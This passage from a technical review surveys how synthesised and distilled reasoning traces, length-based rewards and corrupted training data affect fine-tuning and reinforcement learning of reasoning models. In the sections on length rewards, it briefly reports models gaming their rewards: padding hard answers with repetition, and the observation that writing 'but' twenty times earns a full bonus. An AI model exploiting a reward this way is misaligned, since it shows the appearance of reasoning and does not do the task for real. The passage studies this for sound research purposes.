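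However, the comparison is with a model that had no fine-tuning, and one distilled from R1's traces might have gained as much or more. The reward also favoured the fine-tuned model. Besides correctness and format, it scored how close each response came in length to o1-mini's reasoning on the same problem. This score is the shorter length divided by the longer, so a 500-token response earns 0.25 if o1-mini used 2,000 tokens. A model that has already learned to write long responses earns this reward from the start. The GPQA gain also needs some caution, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model this small can raise its score just by learning to finish with an answer that the grader can read.

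### Variety in the starting traces

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, looked into which synthesised traces make a good start. Their pipeline, Tailor, works as follows:

1. The student attempts some of the training problems.
2. DeepSeek-V3 reads one correct attempt and three failed ones, along with the right answers, and works out what went wrong.
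3. It writes an instruction for reasoning in a way that avoids or repairs such errors. Repeating this gives 25 different instructions, which the researchers call primitives.
4. DeepSeek-V3 solves a set of problems, following one of the instructions each time, to produce 8,000 traces.

They compared Tailor with several other ways of writing the traces, using student models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were computer-generated school arithmetic problems and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver deduces which characters always lie. For both tasks, a program can write a complete, correct solution to every problem.

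On the arithmetic problems, models trained on the perfect solutions had some of the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, but they gained little from reinforcement learning and were overtaken by models trained with other methods. The program that wrote these solutions solves every problem in the same way. A model trained on them probably does too, so its attempts at a given problem tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO and similar algorithms with no differences in reward to learn from.

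Tailor's students finished highest in almost every test. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic, which did slightly better with traces that demonstrated four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Such a small model may be unable to absorb 25 styles. For a larger student, increasing the number of instructions from 4 to 25 improved the final result with the same number of traces. But more variety does not always help. When the researchers raised DeepSeek-V3's temperature to 1.6, the traces became so poor that the student's accuracy was close to zero even after reinforcement learning.

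Yao and colleagues did not include traces from a reasoning model in the comparison, and they limited responses to 4,000 tokens. The experiment is good evidence that varied traces are better than uniform ones, but it does not show whether synthesising varied traces can match distillation on harder mathematics.

### Keeping length under control

Long reasoning makes reinforcement learning harder, because a response that hits the output limit has no final answer and so earns no reward. Yeo and colleagues found that this incentive did not reliably teach models to finish in time. They gave two models distilled from QwQ a reward of 1 for each correct answer and no other reward. Their responses grew until they reached the limit of a 16,000-token window, and both models' accuracy on MATH-500 fell.

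Their solution was a "cosine reward" that depends on length as well as correctness. For a response of *L* tokens and a limit of $L_{\max}$, it is

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ the reward just before the limit. Right and wrong answers have their own values. In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, while the reward for a wrong one rose from −10 to 0. Hitting the limit cost −10. This gives:

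| Length as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| ¼ | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| ½ | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| ¾ | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |

The last column shows the probability of being correct at which a final answer has an expected reward of zero. An early answer with only a 60% chance of being correct has a negative expected reward, so the model does better to keep working unless its answer is almost certain to be right. With this reward, response length and training accuracy became more stable, and scores on other tests improved.

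Rewards that depend on length need carefully chosen values. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for a right answer grow with length, from 0 to 10, responses became explosively long. Even the better settings penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, so after enough training the model padded its answers to hard problems with repetition. They fixed this with a penalty of 0.05 on each token in a repeated run of 40, which shortened responses and raised accuracy.

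Another experiment in the same series shows why words like "alternatively" are a poor target. PPO can discount a reward so that earlier tokens in the response receive less credit for it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a useful step 1,000 tokens before the end gets about 0.004% of the credit. At this discount, the model began using "alternatively" more often and abandoning approaches quickly, and its MATH-500 score fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. With no discount on the main reward, the score rose to 57.8%.

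Chen and colleagues tried rewarding length and reflection words directly. Each response received 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus one of two bonuses:

$$\frac{L}{L_{\max}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\min(A, 20)}{20}$$

where *A* counts the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". The length bonus looks safe, since it never exceeds 1 and a wrong answer can never beat a right one. It did make responses longer, but more of them hit the limit and accuracy suffered. One likely reason is that, under a group-relative method such as GRPO, the bonus gives the longest response in a group of failures a positive advantage, so the model learns to fail at greater length.

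The word bonus avoided this drop in accuracy, but Chen and colleagues report no improvement from it. A student can earn the full bonus by writing "but" twenty times. Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where correct responses were longer than incorrect ones, which lengthened responses but also reduced accuracy. They conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning and do not cause it.

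Developers can penalise responses that hit the limit or leave them out of the update (known as masking or overlong filtering). T1's recipe penalises them, along with repetition and garbled text. Without the penalty, 16.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses exceeded the limit by step 120, and MATH-500 accuracy was 76.4%. With it, the figures were 1.6% and 81.2%.

Liu and colleagues found that whether masking or penalising works better depends on the token limit. Masking was clearly better at 8,000 tokens, made little difference at 24,000, and was slightly worse at 32,000, where it scored 70.2% on AIME 2024 against 71.4% for penalising.

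These results are consistent given how each model started. T1's students wrote fairly short responses at first, and none exceeded the limit at step 40, so responses that later exceeded it were probably rambling or repetitive. Liu and colleagues started with a model distilled from R1 that exceeded the 8,000-token limit about 30% of the time. Many of those responses were presumably sound reasoning that needed more tokens, and a penalty would have discouraged it. Penalising overlong responses can therefore harm a distilled model even if it suits one first trained on synthesised data, at least while the limit is tight.

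### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but other groups soon did. Chen and colleagues trained the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to produce STILL-3-1.5B. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.67% to 39.33% and its average over four mathematics tests from 42.91% to 49.33%, while making its responses slightly shorter. They had trouble getting the larger Qwen2.5-7B past 30% on AIME with reinforcement learning alone.

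The size of the AIME gain is uncertain because Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per problem. It also depends on the prompt's wording. When they added a request to reason step by step, STILL-3-1.5B's score fell to 33.33%, a drop of more than half the measured gain.

The larger distilled models also improved. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, first on mathematics and then on code, and raised its AIME 2025 score by 14.6 points. For version 1.1, Liu and colleagues tested whether a better distilled student would still be better after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of R1's traces, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, then applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics to some of the resulting students.

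The training raised the output limit in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000. In the first stage, accuracy fell and then recovered to about where it began, but skipping this stage led to worse results later. Liu and colleagues suspect that during this stage the model compresses the reasoning it copied from R1. Response length and accuracy both increased in the next two stages. Reinforcement learning after distillation therefore does not always shorten responses, and the effect depends partly on the output limits the developer sets.

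Reinforcement learning reduced the AIME 2024 lead of a student fine-tuned on the largest set over one fine-tuned on a smaller set from 6.6 points to 1.6. It also raised pass@N for large N, so in this case it did more than make the student's existing solutions more frequent.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning also narrows the gap between models first trained on synthesised data and those first trained on distilled data. Chen and colleagues' training curves suggest that it does, but in Yeo and colleagues' experiment the gap on MATH-500 widened from 5.9 to 7.0 points. Yeo and colleagues trained lightly, with four responses per problem, and a longer run might have ended differently. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes up for a shortage of good traces more easily than for differences in what models learn from the traces.

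### Choosing a start by its later results

Several later papers suggest that accuracy after fine-tuning often fails to predict accuracy after reinforcement learning, so developers may need to run the compute-intensive second stage to compare datasets. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a few examples many times, or using a higher learning rate, gave better scores after fine-tuning but smaller gains from reinforcement learning. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that early fine-tuning checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones. Both findings would make sense if long fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions a model will try.

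*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) fine-tuned models on deliberately damaged traces and found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. Every model fine-tuned before GRPO beat GRPO alone, including one that had seen just eight corrupted examples and finished at 69.30%. Bad content in the traces evidently did little lasting harm, and a little fine-tuning was enough to teach the format.

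This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose stronger students also scored higher after reinforcement learning. But those students differed mainly in how many good traces they had seen from a single teacher, so a higher initial score probably reflected a better starting point. Initial accuracy is a worse guide when the traces differ in kind, for example when some are damaged and others intact, or some synthesised and others distilled. T1's 14-billion-parameter model and the students that Yao and colleagues trained on perfect solutions are both examples of this, in opposite directions.

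The right amount of fine-tuning is also unsettled. *SPEAR* (2026) divided the MATH training problems between fine-tuning on a teacher's responses and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B did best when 30% of the problems went to fine-tuning, and its results declined gradually as that share grew. A larger share also left fewer problems for reinforcement learning, so the decline is not necessarily due to too much fine-tuning.

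The content of the examples may matter as well as their number. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, describes experiments on artificial tasks in which reinforcement learning generalised to unfamiliar problems after fine-tuning on separate basic skills, but not after fine-tuning on complete reasoning traces. Nearly all the datasets compared here consist of complete traces.

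Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also make the final model worse. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about videos. The model initially scored 67.1% on the MVBench benchmark, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on an existing set of reasoning traces instead lowered the score to 64.0%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it only to 64.3%. The paper attributes this to low-quality traces, which it says can distort a strong model's behaviour. A large set of poor traces can apparently do damage that reinforcement learning does not repair, even if eight corrupted examples may be harmless.

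## What a model learns from a trace

The behavioural hypothesis, as Yu and colleagues call it, holds that fine-tuning on traces mainly teaches a model to organise knowledge it already has, by splitting a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and that new facts and correct answers matter less. A model that benefits from eight corrupted traces, for example, is probably not learning mathematics from them.

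If the hypothesis is right, synthesised traces should be able to match distilled ones. An ordinary model can follow an instruction to check its work and try another approach, even though it cannot solve the hardest problems.

### Four habits on a number puzzle

The best evidence that constructed traces can work is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Sprague and colleagues also used. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's responses grew much longer and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

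To explain the difference, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any further training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked. Llama-3.2-3B therefore had few such behaviours for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

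Gandhi and colleagues then taught Llama the habits it lacked. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that does not reason at length, to solve Countdown puzzles using only certain habits. This gave them five sets of 1,000 training traces: one with backtracking alone, three that paired it with another habit, and one with all four habits. After a short round of fine-tuning on these traces, which the researchers call priming, Llama improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. The traces are synthesised because a model that does not reason at length wrote them and a prompt specified the reflection.

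Three further tests narrow down the cause:

- **Length.** Llama reached only about 30–35% when the priming traces contained placeholder text of the same length, or no reasoning at all.
- **Correctness.** Priming on traces that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming on correct ones.
- **Subject.** The researchers sorted web pages about mathematics by whether they showed the four habits, and had a Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens from the pages with the habits. The same amount of text from the other pages helped little.

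The web-page test is more convincing than the placeholder test, because placeholder text lacks all the other ingredients of real reasoning too.

When the traces contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Late in training, the unprimed Qwen stopped describing its checks in words and tried one combination after another. Counting words such as "wait" would miss this kind of checking.

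However, Gandhi and colleagues measured success on one puzzle, Countdown, after reinforcement learning and with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Their result shows that constructed traces can be a good start for reinforcement learning on Countdown, but not that they can teach a model to solve competition problems with long chains of reasoning.

### Damaging the content or the order

Damaging part of a trace is a more direct way to find out what it teaches. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered versions. For one set, they used the same number of QwQ traces that had reached wrong answers. To alter the order of steps, they had a Llama model split each trace wherever the reasoning changed direction. They left the written solution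 at the end intact.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Reflection phrases removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 13.3 | 49.5 |
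| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Wrong answers and missing phrases in the traces reduced the student's gain by about a third, while shuffling the steps eliminated it. Students trained on shuffled traces still looked like reasoning models. On AIME, they wrote 18,054 tokens per response, compared with 13,088 after training on unaltered traces, and used 210 reflection phrases instead of 143. More than 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The students also referred to calculations they had never made.

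Li, Cao and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, because the result depends on how much the traces are damaged. Shuffling only a third of the steps gave an average of 62.3, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits.

In the digit test, randomising 70% of the digits is also a milder corruption than it sounds. A randomised digit has a one-in-ten chance of staying the same, so the right digit appears 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. The right digit therefore remains the best prediction wherever the student can still work it out. When all the digits are randomised, each has a 10% chance of appearing, and the student's arithmetic collapses.

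Two other results fit the behavioural hypothesis better than an account based on knowledge. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 QwQ traces using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. Earlier research had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, but here it did about as well as training the whole model. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on just 20 QwQ traces, which cannot contain much new mathematics, and its score on their competition problems rose to 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary 72-billion-parameter model. In their tests with 50 traces, the model scored 21.2% after training on traces with wrong answers, 19.3% with correct ones, and 18.7% when the ten most common reflection phrases were removed.

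### Wrong traces and few problems

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested correctness on more students. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each student on the two sets. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks with the standard training loss:

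| Student | Before | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and two training losses, training on wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct traces gave. Llama lost the most, keeping about 79% of its gain in the runs shown here.

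Student models improved after training on wrong answers, and did not memorise them. After training only on failed attempts at a set of problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of those same problems, up from about 13%. Training on correct answers to them gave 36.4%. Student models also improved when they trained only on problems they could already solve. Qwen3-14B-Base gained about as much from 643 problems it had solved at least seven times out of eight as from 3,000 random ones.

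The number of different problems had equally little effect. For all four students, sampling 500 problems many times gave average scores within 1.2 points of those from sampling 16,000 problems a few times.

However, the main test is weak evidence about long chains of thought, because the teacher was in non-thinking mode and wrote fairly short traces. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with thinking mode on, and the gap stayed small. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5 after training on correct traces and 44.4 after training on wrong ones.

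Many of the wrong traces were also nearly right. One problem is to multiply a long row of fractions in which almost everything cancels. The trace cancels terms as it should but misnumbers them, so it reaches 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to small slips by a competent teacher and not to reasoning that has broken down. The result gives developers a reason to keep failed traces when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 20.4 to 26.4.

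Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base already solved 62.8% of the benchmark problems at least once in 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on correct traces raised this to 69.6%, and on wrong traces to 69.5%, a much smaller improvement than in single attempts. Much of what the student learned may therefore have been to carry a solution through reliably and finish with a readable answer, which is still a behaviour, but a very different one from noticing and repairing a mistake.

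### Why 920 traces beat reinforcement learning

If long traces teach behaviour that a base model rarely shows, a few of them might improve it more than a great deal of reinforcement learning. Hu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (May 2025). They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on one R1 response to each of 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% of responses with wrong answers. They compared the result with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone.

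| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 16.8 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 1,182 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 20.9 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 13,975 |

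The distilled model scores higher in every comparison, though only narrowly against Open-Reasoner-Zero on GPQA. As in DeepSeek's own comparison, the problem count excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

Hu and colleagues attribute the distilled model's lead to trying different approaches and reviewing its own progress. GPT-4o counted nearly eight instances of each behaviour in the distilled model's average AIME 2024 response, and far fewer in the other models' responses. Some of this difference must be due to length, because the distilled model wrote about twelve times as much as the base model. The base model and the versions of it trained with reinforcement learning already showed the four habits from the Countdown study. Those habits may be enough for a model to start improving on a puzzle, but competition problems seem to require using them more often and more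 flexibly.

Hu and colleagues also blocked the distilled model from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, and both behaviours became about 40% less common. The model sometimes wrote similar expressions of doubt in Chinese instead. The drop in score is larger than the one Li, Cao and colleagues saw after removing such phrases from the training data. The two results are compatible, because a student trained without the phrases can learn other ways to change direction, whereas a model blocked from using them after training must find substitutes as it writes. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the student learned more than its teacher's vocabulary.

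### Why constructed traces still did worse

All this makes the direct comparisons between constructed and distilled traces puzzling. Constructed traces contain plenty of reflection, yet training on T1's lowered a student model's MATH-500 score, while training on R1's raised it. The traces that Yeo and colleagues constructed also did worse than distilled ones.

The most likely reason is that much of the constructed reflection has no function. A useful check addresses a doubt raised by the earlier text, and its result affects what comes next. The shuffled QwQ traces contain all the original checks, but few still come after the working they refer to, and training on them was no better than no training. In wrong traces from a competent teacher, however, the checks and changes of direction still follow from the working, even if a mistake makes the answer wrong.

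This is hard to add afterwards, as Du and colleagues found when they tried to improve their human-written solutions. The volunteers' first version scored 5.5%. The second, which divided each solution into stages with headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach", scored 5.0%. Adding simple special cases gave 3.9%. They then noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so conclusions appear before the steps that led to them. They rearranged the text into a plausible order of discovery, but this scored only 4.5%. Either the rearrangement was incomplete or the order of steps is not the only problem.

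Training can also make a model's traces longer while reducing how much it reflects. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), SFT lengthened a model's average trace from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens, but the model backtracked less than before on both correct and incorrect attempts.

Shuffling the steps of the synthesised traces would be a simple and more direct test of this explanation. If the shuffled traces were just as useful for training, the original order taught the student nothing. No one seems to have run this test on T1's traces or Du's.

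The success on Countdown fits this account, since functional reflection is easy to write for a puzzle. A failed attempt is obvious because its result doesn't match the target, and the next step is to try another combination. An ordinary model can write this on request. In a competition problem, recognising that an approach is failing takes mathematical judgement, which the model writing the traces may lack.

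*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) also uses puzzles, because their rules determine whether a branch has failed. This lets it build traces with a chosen number of wrong branches for Countdown, Sudoku and a pattern puzzle called Arc 1D, with up to ten for Sudoku. This property of puzzles may also explain why the rearranged attempts in Sprague and colleagues' experiment helped Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown but not on other tasks.

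Gandhi and colleagues also used an easier test, because they measured accuracy after reinforcement learning, whereas a model tested straight after fine-tuning must already use its new habits well. This difference explains part of the puzzle, but not why Yeo and colleagues' model, which started from constructed traces, still scored lower after reinforcement learning.

Short traces are probably a smaller part of the problem. Yu and colleagues' average scores for three kinds of training text are helpful here:

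| Student | Before | NuminaMath solutions (426 tokens) | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking (1,337 tokens) | Qwen3-4B, thinking (9,062 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 22.8 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 30.3 |

Yu's 1,337-token traces gave between 73% and 91% of the improvement from traces nearly seven times as long. Du and colleagues' synthesised traces were almost as long as Yu's short ones, at around 1,200 tokens, but improved their student far less than QwQ's traces did. Yu's short traces came from a model that can also reason at length, and that model may solve problems more carefully even when it answers briefly.

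Fine-tuning on short text from an unfamiliar source can harm a model. When Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their student on NuminaMath's short solutions instead of QwQ's traces, its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Something similar may have happened with the 5,000 T1 traces, in which case the damage would have come more from style than from failed reflection.

Too little variety in the training data is the least convincing explanation for low scores after fine-tuning. The number of different problems had little effect on Yu's student models, and Du's synthesised sets did not benefit much from having 50 to 100 solutions per problem. The human solutions varied most in style but led to the lowest scores. Variety of approach may still matter for later reinforcement learning, as it did for the student models that Yao and colleagues trained.

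If the main fault is reflection that serves no purpose, better pipelines should be able to correct it. *The Molecular Structure of Thought* (2026) examines the same problem, that student models fail to learn long reasoning from people and ordinary models, and attributes it to the structure of the traces. Its synthesis method, Mole-Syn, guides a pipeline to produce traces with structures that a student can learn. The paper reports better benchmark scores and more stable reinforcement learning.

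## Problems with distilled data

Distilled traces contain effective reflection, which most constructed traces lack. But some student models are too small to learn from it, and a student can also pick up unwanted habits from its teacher.

### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH training problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote short ones. A second comparison used two ordinary teachers of different sizes, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, from primary-school problems to AIME, for eight of the students:

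| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
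| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Teacher size mattered less, and only the two smallest students lost more than a point by learning from the larger teacher. Each score comes from a single answer per problem, so a difference of a point or two means little, but both model families show the same trend.

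Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the knowledge to follow long reasoning. As evidence, they found that the gap between training on long traces and training on short ones was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. They also found that fine-tuning most changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which suggests that the students had mainly learned the teacher's style.

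Their remedy is to mix one long trace with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with this mixture, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones. Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1, compared with 33.1 and 32.5. The advantage over long traces alone is fairly convincing, since Qwen's MATH score rose from 56.2 to 64.7. The advantage over short traces alone is not convincing, because for both students more than half of it comes from three extra correct answers on a 40-question test.

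### The dip after a few thousand traces

The small students might also have needed more than 7,500 examples. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's correct mathematics traces. They averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME.

Every model family lost accuracy at first. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% after 8,000 traces, but passed its original score with 16,000 and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to score slightly higher than it had originally. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and recovered only to 15% even with 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B did not fully recover either, starting at 14% and finishing at 11%.

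Luo, Li and colleagues think that student models learn the style of long reasoning before they learn to use it. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection rose from below 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps and never corrects any, it gets a 10-step solution right about 90% of the time and a 60-step solution right about 55% of the time.

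Reflection should catch such errors, so this explanation holds only if the student model checks its work poorly, as it evidently did. A model trained on 8,000 traces kept writing "wait" and restating equations while repeating similar arithmetic mistakes, whereas one trained on 64,000 traces checked its steps more effectively.

The training settings may have made the dip deeper. All the runs used the same learning rate, but the batch size grew from 8 examples in the smallest run to 128 in the largest. Small batches give noisier updates, which could hurt performance on their own. Training on a few thousand traces can also improve a model. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer and stronger model, on 2,500 long traces in batches of 32. Its MATH-500 score rose from 77.8% to 94.9%.

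The dip may also partly explain the T1 experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half its MATH-500 accuracy after training on 5,000 synthesised traces. The instruction-tuned version of that model also lost accuracy after training on 8,000 of R1's traces, so the small amount of data may have been part of the problem. But the T1 student's responses averaged only 1,151 tokens, so errors building up over very long text are unlikely to be the cause.

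Using more traces is the obvious remedy, and it also helps later reinforcement learning. Luo, Li and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on three small Qwen models. Afterwards, models fine-tuned on 8,000 traces still performed worse than models with no fine-tuning, while those fine-tuned on 128,000 performed better, including the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which had been worse before reinforcement learning. For a model of this size, mixing in short traces therefore makes most sense when the developer has only a few thousand long ones or does not plan to use reinforcement learning.

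### Long answers to easy problems

Reasoning models often overthink, spending far more tokens than needed on easy problems. In an extreme case, QwQ-32B spent 1,500 tokens on 1 + 1 + 3. Student models trained on their outputs can also overthink, sometimes even more than their teachers.

Luo, Li and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on R1's traces with 400 arithmetic expressions of 5 to 15 operations, in which every intermediate result was a whole number. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used about 600 tokens per problem. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, it used about 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

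The o1-derived student in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* had a milder version of the problem. On AIME it used slightly fewer tokens than o1-preview, but on the easier MATH-500 it used about half as many again:

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 944 |
| o1-preview | 85.5 | 1,501 |
| Distilled student | 87.2 | 2,235 |

The choice of training problems probably contributes. Developers tend to remove easy problems, and some favour long traces, so the training data contains few examples where a short answer is enough. DeepSeek's short traces for sums such as 1 + 1 supply such examples.

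Further training can also shorten responses. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed set of long traces and found that response length rose sharply, then gradually fell. Models usually did worst when their responses were longest. Using more data or a larger student can also reduce length. With 32,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, while the less accurate 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 5,000. The smallest models in both studies tended to keep producing long responses. For these models, reinforcement learning can shorten responses further, as can removing repeated attempts from the traces before training.

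### Reasoning outside mathematics

Most long-CoT datasets are mostly mathematics, so it matters whether the reasoning models learn from them carries over to other subjects. Ren and colleagues trace the common view that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, which used artificial tasks and no long CoT. Later in 2025, Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics.

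Ren and colleagues first reproduced that pattern. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long traces from Qwen3-32B. The model improved substantially at mathematics but only a little at coding and science, and it got worse at following instructions. When they continued for eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, then recovered and ended above where they had started.

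To find out what the student was learning, the researchers repeated the eight passes with other data. One set kept the problems and final solutions but left out the long reasoning that led to the solutions. Another used long traces for Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. A third paired the mathematics problems with short human-written solutions from NuminaMath. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

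| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, no long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Long Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The long reasoning accounts for most of the gains in coding and science. On GPQA Diamond, full traces added 19 points, compared with 4 for the solutions alone. The Countdown puzzle contains almost no knowledge that would help with a physics question, so the Countdown result supports the view that student models learn procedures such as checking and backtracking, and can use them in subjects far from the one they trained on.

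Repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%, barely above the original model. Experiments that stop after one pass could therefore easily miss the benefit. Too much training was a smaller risk, since scores fell across the board only with 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

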